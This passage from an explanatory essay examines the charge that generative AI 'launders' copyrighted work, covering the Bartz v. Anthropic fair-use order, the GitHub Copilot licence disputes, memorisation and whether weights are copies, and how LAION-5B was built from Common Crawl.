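# Training-data provenance and the charge that AI systems launder copyrighted human work

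## What the laundering charge claims, with the technical and legal basics

Generative AI models produce text, images and computer code after training on very large collections of the same kinds of material, most of it made by people. Developers copied much of it without asking the owners. Critics call the result laundering because they say training transfers the value of human work into a commercial product but removes the author's name, the licence terms and the liability for copying. Developers answer that training extracts general patterns and that the law allows it. Much of the argument depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of training data came from, how someone obtained it and under what terms.

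### From a novel to an answer

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* is one example. Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes what the company did with their books. In early 2021 an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Over the next eighteen months the company downloaded at least seven million more copies from two shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated books and papers. *The Lost Night* was in all three collections. Anthropic later bought the novel in print, and its contractors cut off the binding and scanned the pages.

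Engineers then picked books from this library for training. They made a working copy of each, removed headers, footers and page numbers, and converted the remaining text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Models need tokens because they are mathematical functions that take only numbers as input. The judge did not follow every title separately, but found at least one work by each plaintiff at every stage.

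The function's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random, determine what it does with its input. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how training sets them. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token the author actually wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this for each position in the training data.

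Loss is the measure of how badly the model predicts. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, and the loss on a passage is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(correct token | the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens predicted. With natural logarithms, a correct token that the model rated at 90% contributes about 0.1, and one that it rated at 20% contributes about 1.6. Certainty contributes nothing.

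A low loss does not by itself show why a text was easy to predict. Someone who has never read *A Tale of Two Cities* can still guess that "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" will continue with an opposite of wisdom. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is much harder to guess from ordinary English because he devised it as grammatical nonsense. Researchers cited by the Copyright Office tested it on Meta's Llama 3. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a 20% probability, then gave each later word more than 90%. The most likely explanation is that the model had memorised the sentence. Memorisation here means that the weights store enough of a training item for the model to reproduce or recognise it. But Chomsky's sentence is famous and presumably appeared many times in the training data, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model has memorised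 a page from the middle of a thriller.

Companies and rights holders who wrote to the Copyright Office disagreed about how much models memorise. Google maintained that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. The advocacy group Public Knowledge noted that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up roughly 80,000 gigabytes. The weights are too small to hold all of those images, but they could still hold some.

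In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) try to reconcile the two camps. They argue that the patterns a model learns range from very abstract to very specific, and that the most specific are the training text itself. On their view, much of what a model learns is generalisation, but some is memorisation, which has already happened by the time the model outputs text verbatim. A developer can therefore filter out verbatim output while the text stays in the model's weights.

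The judge in the Bartz case assumed, without deciding, that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the books. Suppose a customer asks Claude for the opening of a psychological thriller. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If *The Lost Night* was in the training data, it helped set the weights behind every one of those probabilities, along with trillions of word fragments from other sources. The customer gets a page of prose with no author's name, and no step in the process would add one.

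With retrieval, the system searches for documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input. It can cite those pages because it has a record of which ones it fetched, whereas text generated from the model's weights alone comes with no record of its sources.

### Where the word came from

The laundering charge took shape among programmers. In June 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where millions of them store their code, previewed Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. OpenAI had trained the underlying model on code that included GitHub's public repositories. Much of this code carries open-source licences, which let anyone reuse it under certain conditions. Under the GPL, for example, anyone who distributes a modified version must release it on the same terms.

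On 30 June a developer who goes by eevee tweeted that Copilot had trained on "mountains of gpl code" and asked how this was not "a form of laundering open source code into commercial works". The law scholar Andrés Guadamuz quoted the tweet in *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright*, published on TechnoLlama, and disagreed with it. He thought Copilot neither infringed copyright nor breached the licence, because it rarely copied code and the code it did copy was too commonplace. He understood, though, why people might object to their work being used to train a commercial product.

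*GitHub Copilot and Copyright*, a July 2021 roundup by the blogger Michael Tsai, collects other early reactions. The programmer Rian Hunter objected that Copilot put code from copyrighted sources into customers' software without telling them the code's licence. Another developer reported an email in which GitHub's support staff confirmed that training had used all public code on the site, whatever the licence. One reader compared the process to a Bitcoin mixer, a service that pools coins so that nobody can trace them. Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, disagreed with the critics, arguing that short snippets rarely have enough originality for copyright to cover them. She found it astonishing that free-software advocates were asking for the broadest possible reading of copyright.

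The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, treated legality and fairness as separate questions. In *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot*, Robertson (2021) called the service "unacceptable and unjust" because it required proprietary software and ran remotely, not because of how it was trained. He listed open questions about training, including whether it was fair use and whether a trained model is a compiled version of its data. He also reported a concern that it might be unfair, even if legal, for a proprietary company to build a service on volunteers' work.

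By the following summer, the word "laundering" was in headlines. Drew DeVault, a developer who writes as sircmpwn, used it in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022), where he disclosed that he ran a competitor to GitHub. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, then helped bring a class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told ADTmag, in *Class Action Against GitHub Copilot* (2022), that he agreed with those who saw the tool as "a device for laundering open-source licenses". The suit is based on eleven popular licences, all of which require crediting the author.

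Artists picked up the complaint in 2022, when image generators reached the public. In *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022), the writer and technologist Andy Baio raised "the ethics of laundering human creativity", asking whether a company may train on copyrighted art without permission or attribution, let customers imitate living artists without paying those artists, and charge for the service. About a month later he published an essay on "AI data laundering", which used the word more narrowly. In its central passage, preserved in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), Baio wrote that a company can "avoid accountability and potential legal liability" by leaving data collection and training to non-commercial bodies. The image dataset LAION fits this description, since a non-profit assembled it and commercial developers used it.

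In the Copilot complaints, the laundering happens inside the model, which takes in licensed code and outputs code without a licence. Baio's essay instead describes laundering between institutions, which would work just as well if the model memorised nothing. He called it unclear whether training infringes copyright, and said only that the case for infringement is harder to make when the copying took place in a non-commercial setting.

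More recent versions of the charge are broader and focus more on the taking of the work. *AI and the Corporate Capture of Knowledge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) compares technology companies' conduct with that of Aaron Swartz, the activist the US government prosecuted for bulk downloading academic papers. It argues that these companies now take books, journalism, art and personal writing on a far larger scale, often without consent, compensation or transparency, and then sell what they build.

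### Five claims

Someone who speaks of laundering may have any of these in mind, and often has several:

1. Developers took works without permission.
2. The model keeps some of the works' expression.
3. Its outputs pass that expression on.
4. Source and credit disappear on the way.
5. Nobody can be held liable.

Taking, retention and output each need their own kind of evidence, and proof of one does little to prove the others. In the Bartz case, the judge's finding that Anthropic did all its copying without the authors' authorisation settles the taking. The judge assumed, but did not find, that the models had retained the books. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books, and software filters stood between the models and the public. The pirated downloads therefore don't show that Claude retains the books or gives users copies of them.

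The laundering metaphor oversimplifies the loss of credit. Most of the file names in Books3 identified the book inside. Anthropic downloaded catalogues listing title, author and ISBN along with the two shadow libraries, and made its own catalogue of the books it scanned. The court's account therefore shows that Anthropic had rather good provenance records at the library stage. It also had a spreadsheet of what went into various training mixes, which it produced to the authors' lawyers and then clawed back. Outsiders could not see the sources because Anthropic chose not to disclose them.

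The company could not use any catalogue to find out which books lay behind a particular sentence of Claude's. Attribution means naming an output's source or, as a technical task, finding the training items that caused it. A developer might document every file it used and still be unable to attribute a single paragraph. People can also sometimes identify a source without access to the training data. Programmers who saw Copilot reproduce a well-known routine from the video game *Quake III*, including the swearing in its comments, recognised it at once.

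The claim about liability looks doubtful as legal doctrine. Geddes (2024), in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, identifies possible defendants at each point in the supply chain. Whoever compiles a dataset may be directly liable for the copies in it, and whoever trains the model may be liable for the model itself if it contains copies. Companies that adapt or deploy the model may be indirectly liable for outputs they could have prevented, and in some circumstances the user is liable too. A critic can still reply that having so many possible defendants makes it easy for each to blame the next. Butterick made this complaint about GitHub, whose website told Copilot's users that they were responsible for the security and quality of their code.

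### The copyright rules

Copyright gives an author several exclusive rights, and the one that matters most for training is the right of reproduction, or copying. To show infringement in the United States, an owner must prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The Copyright Office considers that assembling a training set "clearly" involves the reproduction right, because developers make copies when they download works, move them between storage systems and convert their formats. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying.

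Whether the finished weights are also a copy depends on memorisation. The law treats an object as a copy if a work is fixed in it and people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a machine. A JPEG file, for example, stores a photograph as coefficients of cosine waves. People can't see the picture in those numbers, but the file is still a copy. The Copyright Office reasons that weights are also copies if they hold a substantial part of a work's protected expression. If so, a firm may infringe by downloading such a model, even if it has trained nothing itself. Copying weights that hold no such expression is not infringement.

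Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular way an author has put something, but not facts, ideas or methods. Geddes gives the example of a photograph of a dog. The photographer can stop others from copying its angle, lighting and composition, but not from photographing the same dog. An artist's general style is normally unprotected too. Bartz can therefore object to a copy of her paragraphs, but has no claim to the psychological thriller genre. Much of the AI imitation that people resent involves only these unprotected elements.

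A licence is permission with conditions, and many open-source licences require the user to keep the author's name and copyright notice. But a licence matters only where the user needs permission. Guadamuz's answer to the Copilot complaints centred on this point. He argued that if a use does not infringe, the user can ignore the licence terms, just as a reviewer may quote a book without asking. On that view, eevee's charge of licence-stripping depends on whether the use infringes copyright.

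Section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act deals more directly with missing names. It forbids removing copyright management information, such as a work's title, author and terms of use, which data cleaning sometimes removes. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, which could be ruinous over millions of works. But as Geddes explains, the owner must show that the developer knew or should have known both that the information was gone and that its absence would induce, enable or conceal infringement. A developer who believed in good faith that training was lawful has a defence.

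The main defence to unlicensed copying in the United States is fair use. A court weighs four factors together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative writing better protected than factual writing;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
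- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and last factors have drawn most of the argument over AI. Google Books copied whole libraries so that people could search them, and courts accepted this as transformative because a search index does not replace the books. The Supreme Court did not accept Andy Warhol's version of a photograph of the musician Prince as transformative, partly because both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. Training can look like either case. Like Google's copying, it extracts statistics that no reader sees, but the finished model can write things that compete with the books it trained on. In Bartz, the judge held that the training was fair use but that the permanent library of pirated copies was not.

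The European Union has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive contains exceptions for copying works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. A commentator in *GitHub Copilot and Copyright* thought that this made Copilot's training plainly legal in Europe. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. The difference lends some support to Baio's worry about non-commercial intermediaries, because a research body may copy works that a company would have to leave alone.

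### Plagiarism and infringement

Many people who feel wronged by AI training call it plagiarism, which means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Copyright law mostly doesn't cover this kind of dishonesty, but universities and publishers punish it under their own rules. A student who hands in a forgotten Victorian essay under her own name has plagiarised, even though the copyright expired long ago. So has a scholar who uses a colleague's idea without acknowledgement, even though copyright doesn't protect ideas. A pirate who sells *The Lost Night* with Andrea Bartz's name on the cover has infringed her copyright but hasn't plagiarised her work.

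The remedies differ too. Crediting the author cures plagiarism but not copyright infringement. Knowing Machines' *Can GenAI companies train their systems on images, text, code* states that a fair use is legal even without compensation, credit or consent. A developer could therefore win every copyright case against it without resolving the complaint about missing credit, or cite the sources of every output and still owe damages for the copying. Open-source code is unusual because the author has made credit a condition of permission to copy, so omitting credit can also be infringement.

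## Arguments that training misappropriates human work, and the replies

Developers deny that copying works for training wronged anyone, though they do not deny the copying itself. Much of the dispute is about the purpose of the copying.

### Copying for the expression

AI companies defend training by citing older technologies that also copied whole works without asking. Google and the HathiTrust library consortium scanned books to make them searchable. The game publisher Accolade copied Sega's code to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Courts excused all three. Charlesworth, in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, argues that the comparison fails. A former general counsel of the U.S. Copyright Office, she reasons roughly as follows:

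1. Courts excused the earlier copying because the copiers were not trying to profit from the authors' expression.
2. Developers of generative AI copy works for their expression, and use it to produce new expression.
3. The earlier cases therefore do not excuse generative training.

She adds that all four fair use factors count against training, so developers cannot reach fair use by another route.

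The evidence that developers want expression is fairly good. The documentation of The Pile, a text collection that included Books3, called books "invaluable" for coherent storytelling. The Authors Guild told the U.S. Copyright Office that companies seek out professionally written books because these help models imitate story structure and character development. The Office observed that developers often train image models on attractive stock photographs, even though footage from street-view cars and security cameras could teach a model what the world looks like.

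Some companies answer that training is "non-expressive". Anthropic told the Copyright Office that training analyses "statistical relationships between words and concepts" and that this has nothing to do with a work's expressive purpose. Google made a similar argument. The Office rejects it because language models train on examples that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and learn how writers choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The Association of American Publishers went further, saying that training extracts only the author's words and their order. That claim is too strong, since a model can state in Finnish a fact it learned from English text.

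The law professor Matthew Sag has a better reply than the companies do, because he does not need to show that developers are indifferent to expression. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI in support of neither party, Sag derives a different principle from the same cases. He argues that courts should consider whether copying communicates the author's original expression to a new audience, rather than why engineers wanted the work. If it does not, the copying does not supersede the original, and it is fair unless it significantly harms the market.

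One of the cases Sag cites counts against Charlesworth's account of the precedents. A plagiarism checker stored students' essays in full and needed their exact wording to make comparisons, yet the court found the copying to be fair use. So copying can be fair use even when it depends on a work's expression. Charlesworth can answer that the checker used the wording only to identify matching text and wrote no essays of its own. But then her objection is to machines that produce new writing, and she has to explain why that is worse when none of the new writing copies the old.

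Her explanation draws on Benjamin Sobel, a copyright scholar who wrote in 2017 that machine learning could extract value from the way authors express ideas, whereas a search index extracts only facts about their books. A model trained on thousands of thrillers has certainly gained from how their authors wrote. But much of what it gained is craft, such as when to withhold a fact or how to end a chapter, and copyright does not protect craft. The evidence about stock photographs and storytelling shows that developers profit from authors' skill, but not that customers receive any author's protected expression. Developers still had to copy the protected text to extract the unprotected craft, and they need a legal justification for that copying. Sag thinks the lack of an audience for the copies largely justifies it, but Charlesworth thinks no precedent extends that far.

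Even "Fair Learning", a standard defence of training by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, calls it a "tougher" question whether a developer may train a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande. Japan's statute makes a similar distinction. According to the Copyright Office, the Japanese exception lets people copy works for AI development so long as they do not aim to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments in them. The exception does not apply if the purpose is even partly enjoyment, and generating material similar to the originals can count as enjoyment. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot that uses the same weights to draft tax letters and bedtime stories.

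### Reading and training

The popular version of the complaint is that training is theft. A company takes people's work without consent or payment, builds a product that it alone owns, and sells that product in competition with the people whose work it took. Many of them could not have agreed, because nobody had thought of training a model on their work when they published it.

Opponents of this argument can accept nearly all of those facts. They reply that copyright reserves only a short list of acts to the owner, and that learning has never been one of them. Anyone who may look at a picture may learn from it, and if artists needed a licence for each influence, few could afford to work. On this view, training is a way for a person to learn from pictures with the help of a tool, so anyone who may look at a picture may also train on it. Using a model to forge a painting is still wrong, just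 as it would be with a brush. This reply does not cover a company that trains on pirated books, because the company had no right to view them.

The comparison with human learners overstates how freely people may copy. The Copyright Office observes that a student could not rely on fair use to copy every book in the library, however much she learned from them. Texaco lost in court for photocopying journal articles for its researchers, though they were free to read the journals and take notes. If the law treated developers as it treats people, they would be free to read works but would still have to justify copying them, and a training run requires several copies. Defenders can reply that any web page reaches its reader as a copy. That is a fair answer for pages that a publisher serves to the public, but not for books behind a paywall.

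A separate objection concerns scale. The Office notes that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own memories and personalities, while training starts from perfect copies and yields a model that can create at superhuman speed. The law professor Robert Brauneis, whom the report quotes, concludes that training "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". Copyright could leave learning unrestricted when a person who had read a thousand romance novels might write one or two a year. Brauneis's point does not depend on how neural networks work, so it is hard to answer with more technical detail.

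Charlesworth instead attacks the analogy by denying that models learn at all. She cites the researcher Melanie Mitchell, who holds that human understanding rests on concepts that people can extend from very few examples, and contrasts this with a program whose output depends entirely on its training works. This is hard to defend as a description of current models, which plainly handle problems that their training data did not contain. Her argument also does not depend on this claim, because a model that learned exactly as a person does would still belong to a company.

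That difference in ownership may be what people resent most. A novelist who has learned from other novelists owns her skill, but she has to write to earn anything from it. A company can run its model for millions of customers at once and keep the revenue. Some opponents of the theft argument concede that this is a real grievance, because employers want equipment they can own in place of workers they must pay. They deny that copyright can address it without also restricting human artists, since a person using software is still using a tool. But European law already distinguishes automated analysis from human learning. The opt-out in the EU's copyright directive covers only an "automated analytical technique", so people in Europe are still free to learn from a painting.

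### Whether the weights are a copy

Suppose that a training developer's copying is fair or long past. An author might still object that the finished model contains her book. The argument for this runs:

1. If a model outputs a work that nobody supplied in the prompt, the work must be in the weights in some form.
2. Some models do output near-exact copies of items from their training data.
3. The law counts an object as a copy if it stores a work stably enough for people to perceive it with a machine.
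4. The weights of those models are therefore copies of those items.

The Copyright Office gives the example of an image model that produces a picture nearly identical to a portrait in its training data when given the name "Ann Graham Lotz". The name alone does not describe her face. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, say a model is not a "magical portal" to another universe, so the likeness must have come from the weights.

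The usual reply is that a model such as Stable Diffusion is far too small to hold all its training images. It could still hold some of them, because its capacity need not be divided evenly among them. A thousand portraits compressed to 50 kilobytes each would fill 50 megabytes, or just over 1% of a 4-gigabyte model.

Another reply concerns what it means for a model to be able to output a text. A language model gives some nonzero probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so in a sense it can output any book ever written, including books it never trained on. But these probabilities differ enormously. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.005. At 20% per token, the odds are about one in 10³⁵, so nobody will ever see it happen.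 Storage in weights is therefore a matter of degree, but the differences are large enough that many cases will be clear. The harder cases are passages with intermediate probabilities and passages that the model produces only after the user has typed in much of the text. For these, the Office asks whether the expression came from the model or from the prompt, and whether the model kept a substantial amount of it.

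Some rights holders argue for a broader conclusion. The National Music Publishers' Association told the Copyright Office that a model is an "abstract agglomeration of its training material" and so a derivative work, an adaptation that needs the owner's permission. Charlesworth writes that training encodes works "token by token" into the model, which relies on them for everything it generates. Both claims go beyond the evidence, because a model's weights can depend on a novel without containing it. The average height of a school class, for example, depends on the height of each pupil, but nobody can work out one pupil's height from the average. The Office takes the narrower view that only retained expression counts, which avoids this mistake.

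Early court decisions fit that view. One judge called the theory that Meta's Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations "nonsensical", in a case where the authors had not alleged that the models could output their books. Another let artists proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used Stable Diffusion, because they had alleged that protected elements of their work remained inside it. The Office thinks the different allegations explain the different rulings.

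Whether weights store copies of training works matters a good deal for companies that publish their weights. In the month before the Copyright Office wrote its May 2025 report, users downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times. If those weights held a substantial part of someone's novel, each download would have made another copy of it. The storage argument doesn't help authors whose books left no recoverable text in the weights. They can object only to the original copying or to the missing credit.

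### Credit and pay

In 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style, none of which he had made, for sale under his name on a marketplace for digital collectibles. In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes uses his case to show that generative models have removed the need for skill in imitating an artist. Artists used to manage without a legal right to credit because few people could imitate them convincingly and because creative communities punished those who failed to give credit. Copyright does not protect style, and Geddes finds that trademark law covers only some of these cases.

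Geddes argues against expanding copyright. Since the mid-nineteenth century, a copyright owner who sues for infringement has had to show that the two works share substantially similar expression. Geddes fears that courts will replace this test with one she calls "substitutive similarity", under which it is enough that the new work competes with the old. She objects to the theory of market dilution, which holds that a flood of AI-made works harms authors even if none of it copies them. If courts adopted the test she fears, people who write romance novels without AI could be sued by earlier romance novelists. The danger may be less than she suggests, because judges consider dilution only when a defendant has already copied something and claims fair use, and a novelist who has only read her rivals' books has copied nothing.

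She proposes instead a right to attribution specific to AI. Congress could require a generated work's metadata, the information stored with a file, to list the copyrighted works used in training. Viewers who liked the style could then find the person who developed it, and artists would recover some of the reputation and business they now lose. Everyone else would remain free to make new work.

The practical problem with the proposal is deciding what to disclose. A list of every copyrighted work in the training data would run to millions of entries and would be the same for each picture. A list of the works that influenced one picture would be useful, but someone has to be able to compute it. Disclosure is easy when the user typed the artist's name, since the system could repeat the name in the metadata, but many other cases will be harder. Credit may also do little for an illustrator whose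 former clients now generate their own pictures instead of hiring her.

The trade group TechNet told the Copyright Office that users cannot readily tell which works a model trained on, and offered this as proof that training extracts only unprotectable elements. Critics see the same untraceability as the laundering itself. TechNet's inference is weak. Users may be unable to identify the works simply because the developer keeps the list secret, and a model that never quotes a book may still have been trained on an illegal copy of it.

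In *ARTificial* (2024), Micaela Mantegna doubts that copyright law can deliver consent, credit or pay. She agrees with the artists that AI companies have unethically appropriated their work, and says explicitly that she does not want the labour to go unpaid. But she argues that lawsuits are slow, expensive and unpredictable, and that their reach stops at national borders. In a class action, artists have little control over strategy, may never claim their share, and can lose the right to sue separately. Any money that comes in may stay with the publishers and studios that hold the rights. Stronger copyright could even harm the creative industries it was meant to support, an outcome she calls "ouroboros copyright" after the snake that swallows its own tail.

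The point about intermediaries is persuasive. If the law created a right to license works for training, a publisher could demand that right in its standard contract, and most authors lack the bargaining power to refuse. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, lists licensing deals in its brief in the OpenAI litigation, and these involve companies such as the Associated Press, The New York Times, Getty Images and Universal Music. The deals show that AI companies can pay for material, but not how much of the money reaches the reporters, photographers and musicians who made it.

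Mantegna also describes a problem that applies to Geddes's proposal, though she was not writing about it. Many European countries already give authors a right to credit that is separate from their economic rights, but employers get around it with confidentiality agreements and contracts in which workers promise not to claim authorship. An attribution right for AI would therefore need to be one that artists cannot sign away.

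She also asks why only artists should be paid. Training also depends on people who label data and moderate content, often in poorer countries and for low wages. A copyright remedy would reward artists but not these workers. She mentions taxation, culture funds and a universal basic income as alternatives, but leaves them for later work. Her essay therefore establishes that copyright is a bad way to pay artists, but not that a better way is available.

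### The Copyright Office's answer

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, is the most thorough official attempt in the United States to settle these arguments. It does not fully adopt either side's position. The Office thinks that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will "often be transformative". It compares copies of *The Big Sleep* with a language model that can translate emails and correct grammar, and says it is hard not to see a transformation.

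How transformative the training is depends on what the developer does with the model. The Office considers training most transformative when the model only moderates social media content, and least transformative when a company trains an image model further on a popular animated series and then uses it to generate the same characters. A music model falls in between. If it generates new recordings for the same listeners, the training is "at best, modestly transformative", but using the same model to remove distortion from old recordings would be more transformative. Filters also matter, because a system that effectively refuses to reproduce works is less able to replace them. The Office is harsher on retrieval, and considers a system that fetches and summarises news articles less likely to be transformative than one that returns links.

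The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to this approach in Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*. It argues that the Office confuses training a model with using it, and that a court should ask only whether the model is a new creation with its own purpose. But the Office can cite precedents that the foundation itself favours. In the Google Books case, judges considered the search service for which Google had made the scans, and excused the scanning because of it. A court that considers the later use when it is a search engine should also consider it when it is a song generator. The foundation has a stronger argument when it says that a general-purpose model has countless possible uses, and that a few harmful ones should not decide the matter. Sag would narrow down the relevant uses by judging the training on what the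 model outputs under realistic conditions.

They also disagree about piracy. The Copyright Office says that knowingly training on pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question. Techdirt's article replies that the Supreme Court doubts whether bad faith matters at all. The Office had anticipated this objection, and answers that the doubts arose in cases where an owner had refused permission. It says obtaining a work illegally is worse than ignoring a refusal, because owners may charge for access even to people who will make fair use of the work. Sag would count unlawful access as harm to the market in appropriate circumstances.

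The Office gives the critics more support on Andy Baio's worry that companies use non-profit bodies to launder data. Several rights holders' groups had raised the same worry, and the Office adopts their term, "data laundering", in its report. It advises courts to ignore whether an organisation calls itself non-profit, since a charity that charges for its dataset is acting commercially. It recommends that they examine the financial relationships between those who build the dataset, those who train on it and those who sell the product.

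There is still a gap, because the Office also says that a company that trains a model for research and gives the weights away may be too remote from any profit for its use to be commercial. If a court finds this training fair, another firm could download the weights and build a product on them. If the weights hold no substantial protected expression, the second firm has copied nothing that it needs permission for. Neither company is then liable for training, although the second profits from the result. This is close to what Baio described, and it requires no secret arrangement between the companies.

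The report does not bind any court. The Office released it on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version", and the Trump administration promptly moved to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights. On 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), the Supreme Court let her stay in office while litigation over her removal continued. The firm thought she might now publish a final version, which courts and Congress might find persuasive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation regards the report as a policy judgment by an office that should not be making one. That description fits parts of the report, such as its view that the public benefits on each side do not tip the balance. It fits the treatment of memorisation less well, because that follows from the statutory definition of a copy.

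### Facts and values

Evidence can settle some of these disputes. Researchers can test whether a novel is recoverable from a model's weights, and how often ordinary users receive text from the novel. They can also test whether any attribution method is reliable enough for a generated picture's metadata to list the works it identifies as sources. Whether developers could license what they need is also largely a factual question. Sag calls licensing at the scale of the internet impossible, while the Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets exist. Both could be right, because it is much easier to license a news agency's archive than to find the author of every forum post.

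The dispute over the learning analogy is mostly about values rather than facts. Two people could agree about every step of training and still disagree about whether a company may claim the freedom that the law gives to readers. Experiments also can't settle whether credit without pay is enough, or whether authors deserve a share of the value their craft adds to a model, given that copyright never let them charge other authors for drawing on it.

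The legal question of a model's purpose requires both evidence and judgment. A court can find out what share of a chatbot's use goes to writing fiction, but it then has to decide whether that share should count against the company that copied the novels.

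## Records and audits of what went into the training data

Dataset records are the most direct evidence of which works a developer took, and they can also show where an author's name was lost. Few developers publish them in full. The image generator Stable Diffusion is an exception, because outsiders could trace many of its training images to web addresses through a public dataset.

### From web page to image generator

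*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes an image dataset that LAION, a German non-profit association, built using Common Crawl's copies of web pages. Common Crawl, also a non-profit, has copied web pages since 2008 and now publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. LAION's software searched these snapshots for the HTML code that places an image on a page, and kept an image only if the code included alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud to people who can't see the picture.

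About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures so that LAION could check whether each one matched its description. For this it used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If *a* is the vector for the picture and *b* the vector for the text, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To build LAION-5B, LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to convert each image and its caption into vectors, then computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which cut 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, so LAION selected this unusually open dataset using a model with undisclosed training data.

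LAION then deleted the pictures and published a table. Each row gives an image's web address, alt text, dimensions and similarity score, along with estimates of whether it is unsafe or has a watermark. The table has no column for the author, the licence or the page on which the image appeared. The software takes only the image code from each page, so names and licence terms elsewhere on the page are lost. Wikimedia Commons, for example, states the photographer and the licence on a separate page for every picture, but that information reaches LAION's table only if somebody also typed it into the alt text.

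LAION claimed no rights in the pictures. In the dataset's announcement, also titled *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) released the table under a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use with credit, and added, "The images are under their copyright." This statement was accurate, but it left each user to work out the terms for billions of pictures on millions of domains. LAION's download tool could fetch 100 million pictures in 20 hours on a single machine, far faster than anyone could check their licences by hand.

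LAION added the watermark score because watermarks are a nuisance in training image generators, not to make up for the missing ownership data. The detector flagged 6.1% of the English pairs, or about 140 million. A developer who filters these out excludes the stock agencies' watermarked previews, but clean copies of the same photographs on customers' websites would pass the filter.

Stable Diffusion's developers were fairly open about how they trained it. The model card for Hugging Face's *Stable-Diffusion-v1-1* names Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as the developers. They trained the model for 237,000 steps on LAION's English subset and another 194,000 on 170 million high-resolution images, then released the weights under a licence called OpenRAIL. LAION's table and the model's weights each have a new licence. Both licences are valid for what their issuers made, but neither passes on a photographer's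 conditions. A company that builds an app on Stable Diffusion sees only the terms for the weights.

Stable Diffusion's developers had named their dataset, so the programmer Simon Willison could build the search engine for part of it that he describes in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. The search engine covered 12,096,835 rows, about 0.5% of the English subset, chosen for their high predicted beauty. Nearly half of these images came from 100 domains. Pinterest supplied more than a million, and the stock agency 123RF about 497,000.

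Pinterest's share makes credit harder to restore, since its users mostly post pictures they found elsewhere. The sample had 6,292 images from the portfolio site ArtStation, and another 2,740 from other sites with "artstation" in the caption. The address in LAION's table therefore identifies a picture's host, who may not be its creator. In such cases the picture may have lost its credit before Common Crawl copied the page. Only 15 captions mentioned Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name was popular in prompts. That count is a poor estimate of how many of his paintings the model was trained on, because the sample was small and many captions name no artist.

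LAION's public list of image addresses is strong evidence that its software once selected an image, but weaker evidence that Stable Diffusion learned from it. The list contains no digital fingerprints of the images, so an owner can't use it to prove which picture was at an address when a developer downloaded it. A listed picture may also never have reached the model. If each training step used about 2,000 images, 237,000 steps would cover fewer than half a billion, roughly a fifth of the English subset.

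In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION's list included links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took its datasets down, as 404 Media reported. Willison's search tool went offline the same month. LAION released a cleaned version the following year. Outsiders were able to find the abuse images because the list was public, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on the images used to train DALL-E 2.

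### Whether the non-profit shields the company

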